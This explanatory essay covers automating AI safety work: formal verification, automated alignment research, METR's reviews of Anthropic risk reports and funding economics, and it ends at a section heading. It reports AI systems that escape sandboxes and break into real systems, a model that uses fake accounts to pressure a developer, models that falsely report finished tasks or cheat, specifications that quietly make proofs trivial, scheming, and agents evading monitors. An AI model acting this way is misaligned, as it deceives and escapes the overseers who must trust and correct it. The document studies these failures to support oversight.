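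Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such tools. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey says that translating activations into text is proving practical, while a complete account of how a model works has been difficult to achieve. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, so Anthropic still depends mainly on its other safeguards. METR, which saw unpublished examples for its October review of the company's risk report, thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

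## Checking the results: from machine-checked proofs to expert judgment

METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring came from skilled people reading and weighing the evidence, which is slow. At the other extreme, a computer can check a mathematical proof without anyone reading it. AI can now produce code, proofs, experiments and reports much faster than people can review them, so what more compute can accomplish depends largely on how the work must be checked.

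### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal verification means proving that a program has some property on every input it could receive, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. The proof is written in a precise language such as Lean or Rocq, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this checking makes writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

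Proofs used to be too expensive for most software. The standard example is seL4, an operating system core that took about 20 person-years to verify. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4's 8,700 lines of code needed 200,000 lines of proof. At 2,000 hours a year and $150 an hour, the work would cost $6 million, or nearly $700 per line of code. AI at first removed only part of this labor. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early version of Anthropic's coding agent that could complete many complex steps alone but still needed a human "project manager".

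Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a far larger effort, a project with the startup Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random inputs to try to make it crash. A fuzz test might try millions of inputs, while a proof covers every input up to a set size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives that size as 64 megabytes. For inputs below that size, each of the 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

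The proofs are about 180 million lines long according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and a billion according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). Even at the lower figure, reading them at ten seconds a line would take one person 250 working years, but the proof checker makes that unnecessary. During this work, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

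The comparison with seL4 overstates what the AI achieved, because the seL4 project proved more. Its proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification says. The new proofs show only that the test programs don't crash, so a library that returned the wrong answer every time could pass. They also assume a simplified model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and don't cover programs that do several things at once, code that loads other code while running, or faulty hardware. Most computers that run these libraries use x86 chips, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof of its kind for a complete x86 program. In that project, human experts guided leading AI models from the start.

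Checking is more clear-cut in mathematics. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. It wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate results. Reviewers had needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's original 129-page proof. To know what Claude proved, a reader has to check only the one-line statement: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2.

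### Choosing what to prove

Few statements about software are that short or that clear. A proof checker guarantees only that a theorem follows from certain definitions and assumptions. Someone still has to decide whether the definitions describe the real program and whether the theorem covers what users need. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a queue that several parts of a program share. The property worth proving could be that the queue never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that no part of the program waits forever. Each property requires a different theorem, so a valid proof may still fail to establish the one users need.

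When AI writes the theorem as well as the proof, it can make the task easier without anyone noticing. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark in which an AI had to formalize the deliberately false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. The AI wrote a version in which *x* had to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. The checker would correctly accept that proof, even though it proves nothing about the original problem.

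Such mistakes are common. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent wrote 89.5% of its graduate-level mathematical statements in a form the computer accepted, but only 60.5% meant what they should. If both figures cover the same set, about a third of the accepted statements were wrong. In another test, leading models wrote specifications for real software and scored nearly 100% on grammar but about 46% on matching the code. When Claude was asked to describe one program, it essentially reproduced a specification from the appendix of a well-known paper. That specification passed every automatic check but had little to do with the program. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but the failures they cite come from other people's studies.

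Compute can partly check specifications too. In the Anthropic project, according to OpenNET, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows the language's rules. The standard version of Python has no such proof, so the rules themselves could have been wrong. To test them, the project ran 1.7 million random programs on both versions. The results matched 99.95% of the time, leaving about 850 disagreements, all known edge cases. This kind of test catches a specification that misdescribes existing software, but it can't show whether the software does what it should.

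In AI safety, formal proofs are most promising for the software around a model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped their sandboxes, and a proof could show that a program inside a sandbox can't write to files outside it. That property is easy to define, but a proof checker can't verify that "the model does not mislead its users" because that claim has no comparable definition.

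### Human hours per result

Kleppmann predicted that cheap proofs would change the economics of verification in two ways. People could afford to verify much more software, and they would also need to, because AI would be writing so much of it. Whether human labor then holds back the supply depends on how the hours divide between setting up a check and using it. If setting it up takes *F* hours and each result needs another *k* hours of a person's time, the average for *N* results is:

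*F*/*N* + *k*

The first term shrinks as output grows, and the second does not. Some invented figures show how much this matters:

| Kind of check | Hours to set up | Hours for each result | Average over 10 results | Average over 1,000 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of one property shared by all programs | 2,000 | 0 | 200 | 2 |
| Proof of a new property for each program | 2,000 | 40 | 240 | 42 |
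| Expert judgment | 100 | 200 | 210 | 200 |

The three take about the same amount of labor for ten results, but for a thousand, checking a shared property takes a hundredth of the hours that expert judgment does. "Does not crash" is a shared property, so Claude could move from one library to the next without waiting for someone to write a specification. A team that wanted to prove each library fully correct would be in the second row.

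Existing checks can become less informative when AI makes work easier to produce. Keles estimates that AI has increased the world's supply of software perhaps tenfold and its supply of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. When a verified program took years to produce, other specialists reviewed it and built on it, and its developers had their reputations at stake. Readers could assume that the developers had proved something worthwhile, although even those programs sometimes had bugs. Reviewers can't examine a thousand times as many programs. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties they have proved and what they assumed without proof.

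### Safety judgments without a score

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a measurement improved. In "normal science", which includes mathematics, they ask whether an experiment is informative or a hypothesis fits the data. Conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, allows neither kind of test, so people can only think about whether an argument is right. They have a much worse record of reaching agreement on such questions.

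Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is normal science, and he is optimistic about automating it. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, are less optimistic. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), they consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next generation is safe. They worry that the plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

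The argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a test result means. Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful model would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance, so they test honesty in staged situations or study weaker models, then judge how well the results apply to powerful models in real situations. Bowkis and colleagues add that even tasks that look well defined require such judgments. For example, an agent that automates red-teaming chooses which behaviors to look for, how to build the environment and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

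Both sides therefore accept that agents can run the experiments. They disagree about how much of the remaining judgment people can check, and Carlsmith concedes that the conceptual part may be much harder to automate. A company has to make that judgment whenever it decides on a release, so it can't wait for better methods.

### Evidence that fails together

Another task with no clear standard is combining many studies into one estimate of risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims of its own. Each study has a 10% chance of clearing a scheming model by mistake and always clears an honest one. If the studies' mistakes are independent, a few favorable results make scheming very unlikely. But suppose all the studies share an assumption about how models behave, with a 5% chance of being wrong, in which case every study clears every model. The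 chance that the model is scheming then falls much less:

| Favorable studies | Mistakes independent | One shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1 in 40 billion | 1.2% |

Adding eight studies to the first two lowers the risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Reducing the doubt about the assumption from 5% to 1% would lower the risk from 1.2% to 0.25%. A funder who pays agents by the study is therefore likely to get more studies instead of the work on the assumption that would reduce the risk more.

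Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI. Copies of one model have the same weights and training, and agents can produce so many papers that nobody can trace how they depend on one another. Using models from several companies, as Petri does for its judges, would help. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest training agents to condense a large body of research into a few new, informative studies. People could check those more easily, and there would be fewer dependencies to work out.

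### Errors that reviewers miss

Developers train models partly on human approval, which improves the models' work when reviewers can recognize good work. When they can't, training removes only the errors they notice. An agent could then make fewer mistakes than a person and still get more of them through review. Suppose people write 100 papers, 20 of them flawed, and reviewers catch 80% of the flawed ones. Four flawed papers get through, about 5% of those accepted. If agents write 100 papers with only 10 flawed, but reviewers catch just 20% of those, eight get through, about 8% of those accepted.

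Agents may also make errors that reviewers don't expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. A person would be unlikely to make this mistake. Such errors are easy to fix once someone notices them, so they are less concerning than training that hides errors from reviewers.

Current evidence shows that models misrepresent their work, though so far people can often tell. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on such tasks 45% of the time. Researchers can calculate these rates because the tasks have known answers, but nobody can do the same for research whose correct conclusion is unknown.

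The main reply is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people evaluate work they could not evaluate alone. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue for and against a claim until the disagreement comes down to one step that a person can judge. Carlsmith considers it an open question how far such methods go, and doubts that they could let ordinary crowdworkers evaluate new string theory research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate works best when a conclusion follows logically from its steps, so that one bad step refutes it. A safety assessment combines many uncertain and related pieces of evidence, and existing methods have no good way to put those back together. Experts would also still disagree about some of the smaller steps.

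Even so, scalable oversight is useful as long as it makes each judgment easier than the original one. If debate cut each expert review from 200 hours to 50 without causing more mistakes, the same experts could review four times as much work.

### Trusting the process

People often rely on work they haven't checked because they trust whoever did it. Carlsmith similarly recommends judging an AI's research by the process that produced it as well as by the output. Researchers could study how an agent behaves on problems with known answers, examine its internal activity, and use both to predict how it will perform on problems they can't check.

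Training could work the same way. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would then be good at designing new ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that this training can be no better than the tests it uses, which may not measure honesty well. Without a way to evaluate the new tests, nobody can confirm that skill at predicting results carries over to designing tests.

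Some proposals would partly get around this. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of research projects that ended after the agents' training cutoff, and comparing the agents' conclusions with what the researchers found. Another proposal has non-experts use AI to judge work that is hard for them but easy for a specialist, who then supplies the right answer. Both kinds of experiment can produce a score, so agents could run many of them. This fits Carlsmith's argument that automated empirical research can improve the methods for evaluating everything else. Compute would then indirectly reduce the amount of human checking needed, by making each hour of checking more productive.

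Scheming would weaken this approach. An agent that wanted to mislead its developers could do excellent work wherever they could check it and poor work elsewhere. Carlsmith therefore wants either good evidence that an agent isn't scheming or much stricter checks on its output. Bowkis and colleagues leave scheming aside because they think their concerns would remain without it.

### Arguments that people cannot follow

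Bowkis and colleagues add that reviewers could miss errors because the safety of a system far more intelligent than people might depend on reasoning that no person could understand. People can rely on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, even though nobody will read its 13 million lines, because they understand the statement and trust the checker. They could not rely on an argument in this way if it used unfamiliar concepts or instincts learned from huge amounts of data.

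Carlsmith's plan postpones this difficulty. Its first goal is an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Other experts should mostly be able to follow such an AI's arguments. Large numbers of these AIs could then work on the harder problem. People could review the work while it continued and step in when they found a problem, instead of approving every step before the next began. This would avoid delaying the agents, but the reviewers would still have only so many hours.

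### Learning from failure

Science has recovered from many bad judgments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on correcting its mistakes this way, because researchers might discover a mistake only by releasing a dangerous AI.

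The point is strongest for systems that could do irreversible damage. Present models fail in ways that people survive and can study, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in them is often easy to catch. But researchers can't always tell what to conclude from a failure. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better when researchers repeated the scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Repeating the scenario another thousand times would measure the difference between the models more precisely but wouldn't explain it.

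### Building the capacity to judge

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that progress in alignment research depends mainly on the capacity of institutions, and that structural barriers hold it back more than a lack of intelligence does. The paper challenges the idea that alignment research will speed up automatically as AI improves. Some researchers and forecasters have inferred from that idea that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

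The argument that institutions are the main limit on safety work is convincing for safety judgments. A company can rent a million hours of agent labor in a week, but it can't find outside reviewers whom others trust, negotiate what they may see, and give someone the authority to delay a release in the same week. The argument is less convincing for research whose results can be graded by outcome. Chen and colleagues' agents repaired well-measured failures with little more than computers, benchmarks and a small team, so institutions may be only a minor limit on that kind of work.

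### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of part of an Anthropic risk report is an example of expert checking. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. They worked only from the internal version of the August report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed parts of the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

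They had to assess an argument that supports each claim with different kinds of evidence. For instance, Anthropic claims that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere is "very unlikely". It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, the way it trained the new models, and its alignment assessment of them. It says two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify the stronger conclusion if their weaknesses were unrelated. But if models behave well because they recognize tests, both the experience with earlier models and the new assessment become less reliable. Anthropic lists test awareness among the argument's limitations.

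Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

Anthropic could have used more compute to improve parts of the evidence by running more audits, testing its monitors on more examples of misbehavior and looking harder for hidden abilities. But the reviewers also had to judge whether the company had considered the right dangers and whether behavior in tests predicted behavior in use. Their doubts about the monitoring came from examples that Anthropic already had and left out of the public version. Outsiders didn't have permission to see those examples, and more compute would not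 have changed that. Having Claude review the assessment costs very little, but Claude is closely related to the models under review and may share their blind spots.

An argument for low risk that relies on limited capabilities also works only for a time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied on limited capabilities for much weaker models. As models improve, the argument has to depend more on alignment and safeguards, where Jurkovic and colleagues found the evidence least convincing.

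Outside review can change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR then wrote an updated review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

Reviewers have since gained better access. Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, along with company hardware and desks, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, but it can remove confidential information.

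Access to more information did not settle every question. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but they thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. On how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Other companies have given outside reviewers access less regularly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined a single month.

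Preparing for a reviewer can expose a mistake. In July 2026, Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during security tests that should have been isolated. The search found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, but it missed a set of relevant transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic found those transcripts in August while gathering files for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, which would have taken people more than 1.5 million hours at ten minutes each. The larger scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

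## How much money automated safety work could absorb

Claude read 9.2 million suspicious transcripts for Anthropic. At $150 an hour, people would have charged about $230 million to review them, and the company would almost certainly not have paid that. When AI makes safety work cheaper, buyers order work they would never have paid people to do, so their total spending can rise.

### When a lower price raises the bill

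Whether spending rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases grow when the price falls by 1%. If it is above 1, purchases grow faster than the price falls and the bill goes up. After a tenfold drop in price, constant elasticities would have these effects:

| Elasticity of demand | Quantity bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much |
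| 1 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

Nobody appears to have measured this elasticity for safety work, but the 1,000-hour audit shows how it could exceed 1. A company that releases four models a year and has people audit each one pays $480,000 a year. If AI does 700 of the hours, each audit costs about $38,500. The company might then audit versions it saves during training and updates it makes after release as well. If it audits 24 versions a year instead of four, it pays about $924,000.

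The experts' workload grows too. Each audit still needs 300 human hours, so 24 audits take 7,200 hours, compared with 4,000 before AI. If experts could reuse the threat models and judgments from a full audit, and this cut the human work on each later version to 50 hours, the 24 audits would take only 2,200 human hours. They would cost about $324,000, which is less than the company used to pay for four.

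Some kinds of safety work can absorb only a limited amount of money. Anthropic's weapons classifiers already screen the traffic they protect, so the cost of running them fell when the company made them more efficient. Spending on them will grow again mainly if traffic grows or if Anthropic decides to screen for more kinds of harm.

Searches for dangerous abilities have no such limit, and they may become more expensive. In Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, James Tillman argues that some recent models keep improving on a task when they use far more compute than they ever used on one task in training. To rule out a dangerous ability, an evaluator then has to test the model with a very large budget. Running 100 tasks at $10 each costs $1,000. If an attacker might spend 10,000 times as much on a task, matching that budget would cost $10 million per model.

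### What lower risk is worth

A company's demand for safety work is a poor guide to how much society should spend, because many of the people an AI catastrophe would harm have no say in the company's budget. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates the value of reducing the chance that AI kills everyone, counting only the interests of people alive now. US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

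How much to spend also depends on how far spending lowers the risk. If *s* is the best share of income to spend, then:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

Here η (eta) is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ (delta) is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With values Jones considers cautious (η = 0.01, δ = 1% and *V* = 180), the share is about 1.8%.

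Jones's full model starts with a 1% risk over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year. When Jones varied the assumptions at random, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

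These shares look too high by Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The model appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's. If all ten years' costs were counted, the same assumptions would justify no spending at a 1% risk, but about 8% of GDP a year at a 5% risk. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

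The case for large spending therefore still holds if the risk is as high as those researchers think and if money can reduce it. One percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, hundreds of times what safety funders now give. But Jones had to assume how effective the spending would be, and no one has measured that for automated safety work.

### Grants that grow with the evidence

Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, proposes a way to find out. In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, he suggests that funders pay for automated safety work in stages and release more money when the results justify it. A grant might grow like this:

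| Stage | Automated work | Salaries and other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, one year | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Second | $10 million | $4 million | $14 million |
| Third | $100 million | $8 million | $108 million |

From the first stage to the third, spending on automated work grows 33-fold, while other costs grow only fourfold. A project could fit that budget only if its output grew much faster than its staff.

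Before the first stage, the funder and the organization agree on what evidence would justify the second. By default, this evidence is a plot of a safety measure against money spent. To reach the third stage, the organization might have to add four more points that show little sign of diminishing returns. The last two stages could be only a few months apart. If the $100 million worked, the organization would have to publish its method, and a further grant might reach $1 billion.

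Plotting spending on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same space, can make diminishing returns look steady. Suppose a search finds 20 serious flaws for $1 million, 30 for $10 million and 40 for $100 million. These points form a straight line on such a plot, but the first 20 flaws cost $50,000 each and the last ten cost $9 million each. A funder should therefore look at what each additional dollar achieved.

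Hobbhahn thinks monitoring is the most obvious candidate. Researchers can insert failures into real transcripts to produce millions of examples, then have one group of agents try to evade a monitor while another improves it. Almost every part of the problem can be scored. Apollo is building a monitoring product, so it stands to gain from grants for this work, but the evidence on monitoring supports his view. Hobbhahn also finds automated auditing promising, but he wants far more realistic and varied scenarios than Petri offers.

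He expects red-teaming to be easier to scale than tests of how models tend to behave, because red-teamers can count the failures they find, whereas judging a test involves questions such as whether the situation is realistic. He is least sure about conceptual research, where he finds current models surprisingly weak and expects many early grants to fail. This order roughly follows his earlier piece *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, which distinguished automating a process that people have designed from automating research itself, including coming up with the ideas.

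The main worry about these grants is that agents will improve the measure without improving safety. Hobbhahn accepts that this may happen. He would look for measures that are harder to game, and if every measure in a program failed, he would end the program and treat the failure as useful evidence. Funding the work in stages limits the loss only if someone notices the problem. A funder who noticed it during the second stage would have committed $19 million instead of $127 million.

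One commenter thought even honest progress on a measure might not be enough. Hobbhahn's example was the number of distinct, seriously misaligned "features", or internal concepts, that researchers find in a model. The commenter pointed out that a well-behaved model may also need a concept of terrible behavior in order to recognize it. The commenter added that $100 million is a sizable fraction of all the money for reducing catastrophic AI risk, so success on the measure should mean having removed a sizable fraction of the risk. Another commenter noted that a new program would take up grantmakers' already scarce time.

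Prizes might use less of that time, because the funder only has to judge results. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private crewed spaceflight, and competing teams spent about $100 million trying to win it. But a safety prize would need an even more robust measure than a grant does, since entrants would have a strong incentive to exploit its weaknesses.

Grants of this size now exist, though with different conditions. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring success and compute needs. The money will pay for researchers, tokens for "semiautomated" reasoning, and chips for small and medium-sized experiments. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

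Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, is one of the four researchers who warned that automated alignment could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments. The new group is counting on mathematical theory to filter agents' ideas better, and it still plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Spending the full grant over two years with an average staff of 60 would provide about $1.3 million per person per year, leaving plenty for compute after salaries.

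### What $100 million buys

Hobbhahn's third-stage budget of $100 million for automated work would buy about 4.5 million agent-hours at $22 an hour, the all-in rate from Anthropic's April experiment. That is enough to run about 520 agents continuously for a year. The same money would buy 667,000 hours of human work at $150 an hour.

Suppose a person spends one hour reviewing every 50 hours of agent work. That adds about 91,000 human hours, which cost nearly $14 million and would occupy 45 people for a year. An agent-hour then costs $25 including review, so agents are better value if an hour of their work achieves at least a sixth of what a person achieves in an hour.

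Finding enough useful work for them is harder. The budget could pay for the April experiment about 5,700 times, but Chen and colleagues' study covered ten kinds of failure, and repeating the search on the same problems would soon add little. Large audits could use more of the money. If realistic trials cost $30 each, the 3 million trials needed to support a one-in-a-million claim would cost $90 million.

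At larger budgets, the supply of reviewers becomes the limit. The count from September 2025 found about 600 people in technical work at safety organizations. If they all did nothing but review, at 2,000 hours a year each, they could supervise this much agent labor:

| Review time | Agent-hours per year | Cost of agents at $22 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One hour per 10 agent-hours | 12 million | $264 million |
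| One hour per 50 agent-hours | 60 million | $1.3 billion |
| One hour per 500 agent-hours | 600 million | $13 billion |

The field has grown since then, and companies could train reviewers from other fields. But the amount of money automated safety work can absorb still depends more on how much review it needs than on the price of tokens. Halving the price of an agent-hour would lower every figure in the last column, because the same reviewers would be supervising cheaper work.

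### How much money may arrive

Before Anthropic listed its shares, Zach Stein-Perlman estimated that nearly $100 billion could eventually go to AI safety philanthropy, mostly from people who own part of Anthropic. Safety nonprofits were using about $1 billion a year. He thought the total was about 30 times what these organizations could absorb, although he noted that another reasonable person put the total at $40 billion.

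Stein-Perlman also judged that the remaining opportunities for donors were several times worse than the average grant, and that doubling the rate of giving would roughly halve the value of an extra dollar. If every further doubling did the same, an extra dollar at $8 billion a year would achieve an eighth of what it does at $1 billion. AI labor could change this if it gave donors something to fund whose value fell more slowly as spending grew. Stein-Perlman thought that buying AI labor might matter a great deal, particularly once AI begins to speed up its own development, but doubted that this meant donors could spend $10 billion or more on it effectively.

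Estimates for philanthropy as a whole are just as uncertain, and nobody knows what share would go to safety. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, puts the likely charitable assets of Anthropic donors and the OpenAI Foundation at perhaps $400 billion in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* He thinks they could plausibly give away 10% a year, which matches the $40 billion that Stan reported. The political theorist Rob Reich replies that wealthy people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year, which would be $4 billion to $6 billion, but that donors who expect AI to transform the world soon have a reason to give much faster.

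The money could also disappear. Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, but said they would have guessed higher. Many safety funders have much of their wealth in AI, so a crash would shrink their budgets at the same time. An 80% loss would reduce Stein-Perlman's $100 billion to $20 billion.

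Actual grants have grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026, the funder committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. It now encourages organizations to ask for larger compute budgets, but it does not say how much of the money buys AI labor.

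### Spend now or wait?

Donors with money in AI companies could also wait to give until AI labor is cheaper and better. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast from July 2026, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill argue for spending most philanthropic money during a period of explosive AI progress instead of before it. They think investments could plausibly grow 10-fold to 100-fold by then. Once AI can fully replace human labor, organizations would no longer need to hire people to grow.

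Falling prices strengthen this argument for work that agents can already do. At $22 an hour, a million dollars buys about 45,000 agent-hours. If the hourly rate fell 13-fold in a year, as Roodman estimates for the price of a fixed level of AI performance, the same sum would buy about 590,000 agent-hours, even if it earned no investment return. The chips that agents use for experiments may not become cheaper that quickly.

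Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that future donors already own AI shares, so their money will grow just as fast. Suppose someone can provide half of all philanthropic funding by giving $1 billion this year. If they wait until that money has grown tenfold to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that Manifund expects from others will have grown to $1 trillion, and their share would be 1%.

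That argument assumes a donor's impact depends on their share of all giving. This is reasonable when donors compete to fund the same few good organizations. The assumption fits agent-hours less well, because the hours another donor buys don't make mine less useful unless we run the same searches or compete for scarce compute.

Manifund's stronger point is that some things take time however much money arrives later. New organizations have to work out what to do and earn outsiders' trust, and funders learn which grants succeed only after making some. Coefficient Giving likewise says organizations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. MacAskill has a related worry about his own case, that scaling philanthropy might depend on real-world lessons that have to be learned in sequence, which no amount of AI labor could speed up.

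Waiting could also mean missing the period when safety work matters most. A comment on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that by the time the money has grown, people may be dead or have lost control, or they may be succeeding, with plenty of funds and few important decisions left. Manifund objects to handing vast sums to a later AI to solve alignment, because that would already give the AI much of the control that people want to keep.

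The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. MacAskill would still fund good opportunities now, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars' worth a year, and thinks the best spending may be whatever lets donors give more effectively later. Forethought's case for waiting is also much weaker for small donors. *We need unhobbled donors* urges them to give early to neglected projects, before the large funders' money arrives.

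For automated safety work, this favors paying now for the parts that take time to develop, such as better measures, trained reviewers and test environments that are hard to cheat in. Donors can postpone some bulk purchases of agent-hours until those are ready. They can't postpone monitoring and auditing models that people already use in the same way, because a cheaper audit in 2029 would come too late to prevent harm in 2027.

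The remaining disagreement is about what share of their budgets large donors should give. According to Manifund, a draft by MacAskill suggests that a large donor might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund would give 30% to 50%. Applied to Stein-Perlman's $100 billion, the draft's share is about $1.7 billion a year and Manifund's is $10 billion to $17 billion a year. If all the money bought agent labor, and every 50 hours of that labor needed one hour of human review, the lower amount would require somewhat more full-time reviewers than the 600 technical staff counted in 2025. The higher range would require about 4,100 to 6,800, unless better automatic checks reduced the need. Manifund would not spend all the money on agent labor, and suggests elections as one alternative.

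## Whether safety keeps pace when both need the same compute

A donor who buys agent-hours competes with every other customer for chips. Inside an AI company the competition is more direct, because the company could use a safety team's chips to train its next model or serve paying customers. The opportunity cost of the safety work is what the company gives up by not doing so. A safety researcher's hour has a lower opportunity cost. The researcher could move to capabilities research, which makes models more capable, but would need time to learn the work and might refuse. By contrast, the company can move chips and AI agents to another team's experiment the same afternoon.

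According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Anthropic's registration statement for its share listing describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded supply. Gan infers that Anthropic turns away some sales to keep chips in research, so it must value those chips at more than the revenue they would bring. If so, the rental price understates what safety work costs the company. Suppose a chip rents for $2.50 an hour but would earn $6 an hour from customers. A week-long safety experiment on 1,000 chips would cost $420,000 at the rental price, but about $1 million in lost sales.

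### How much compute safety gets

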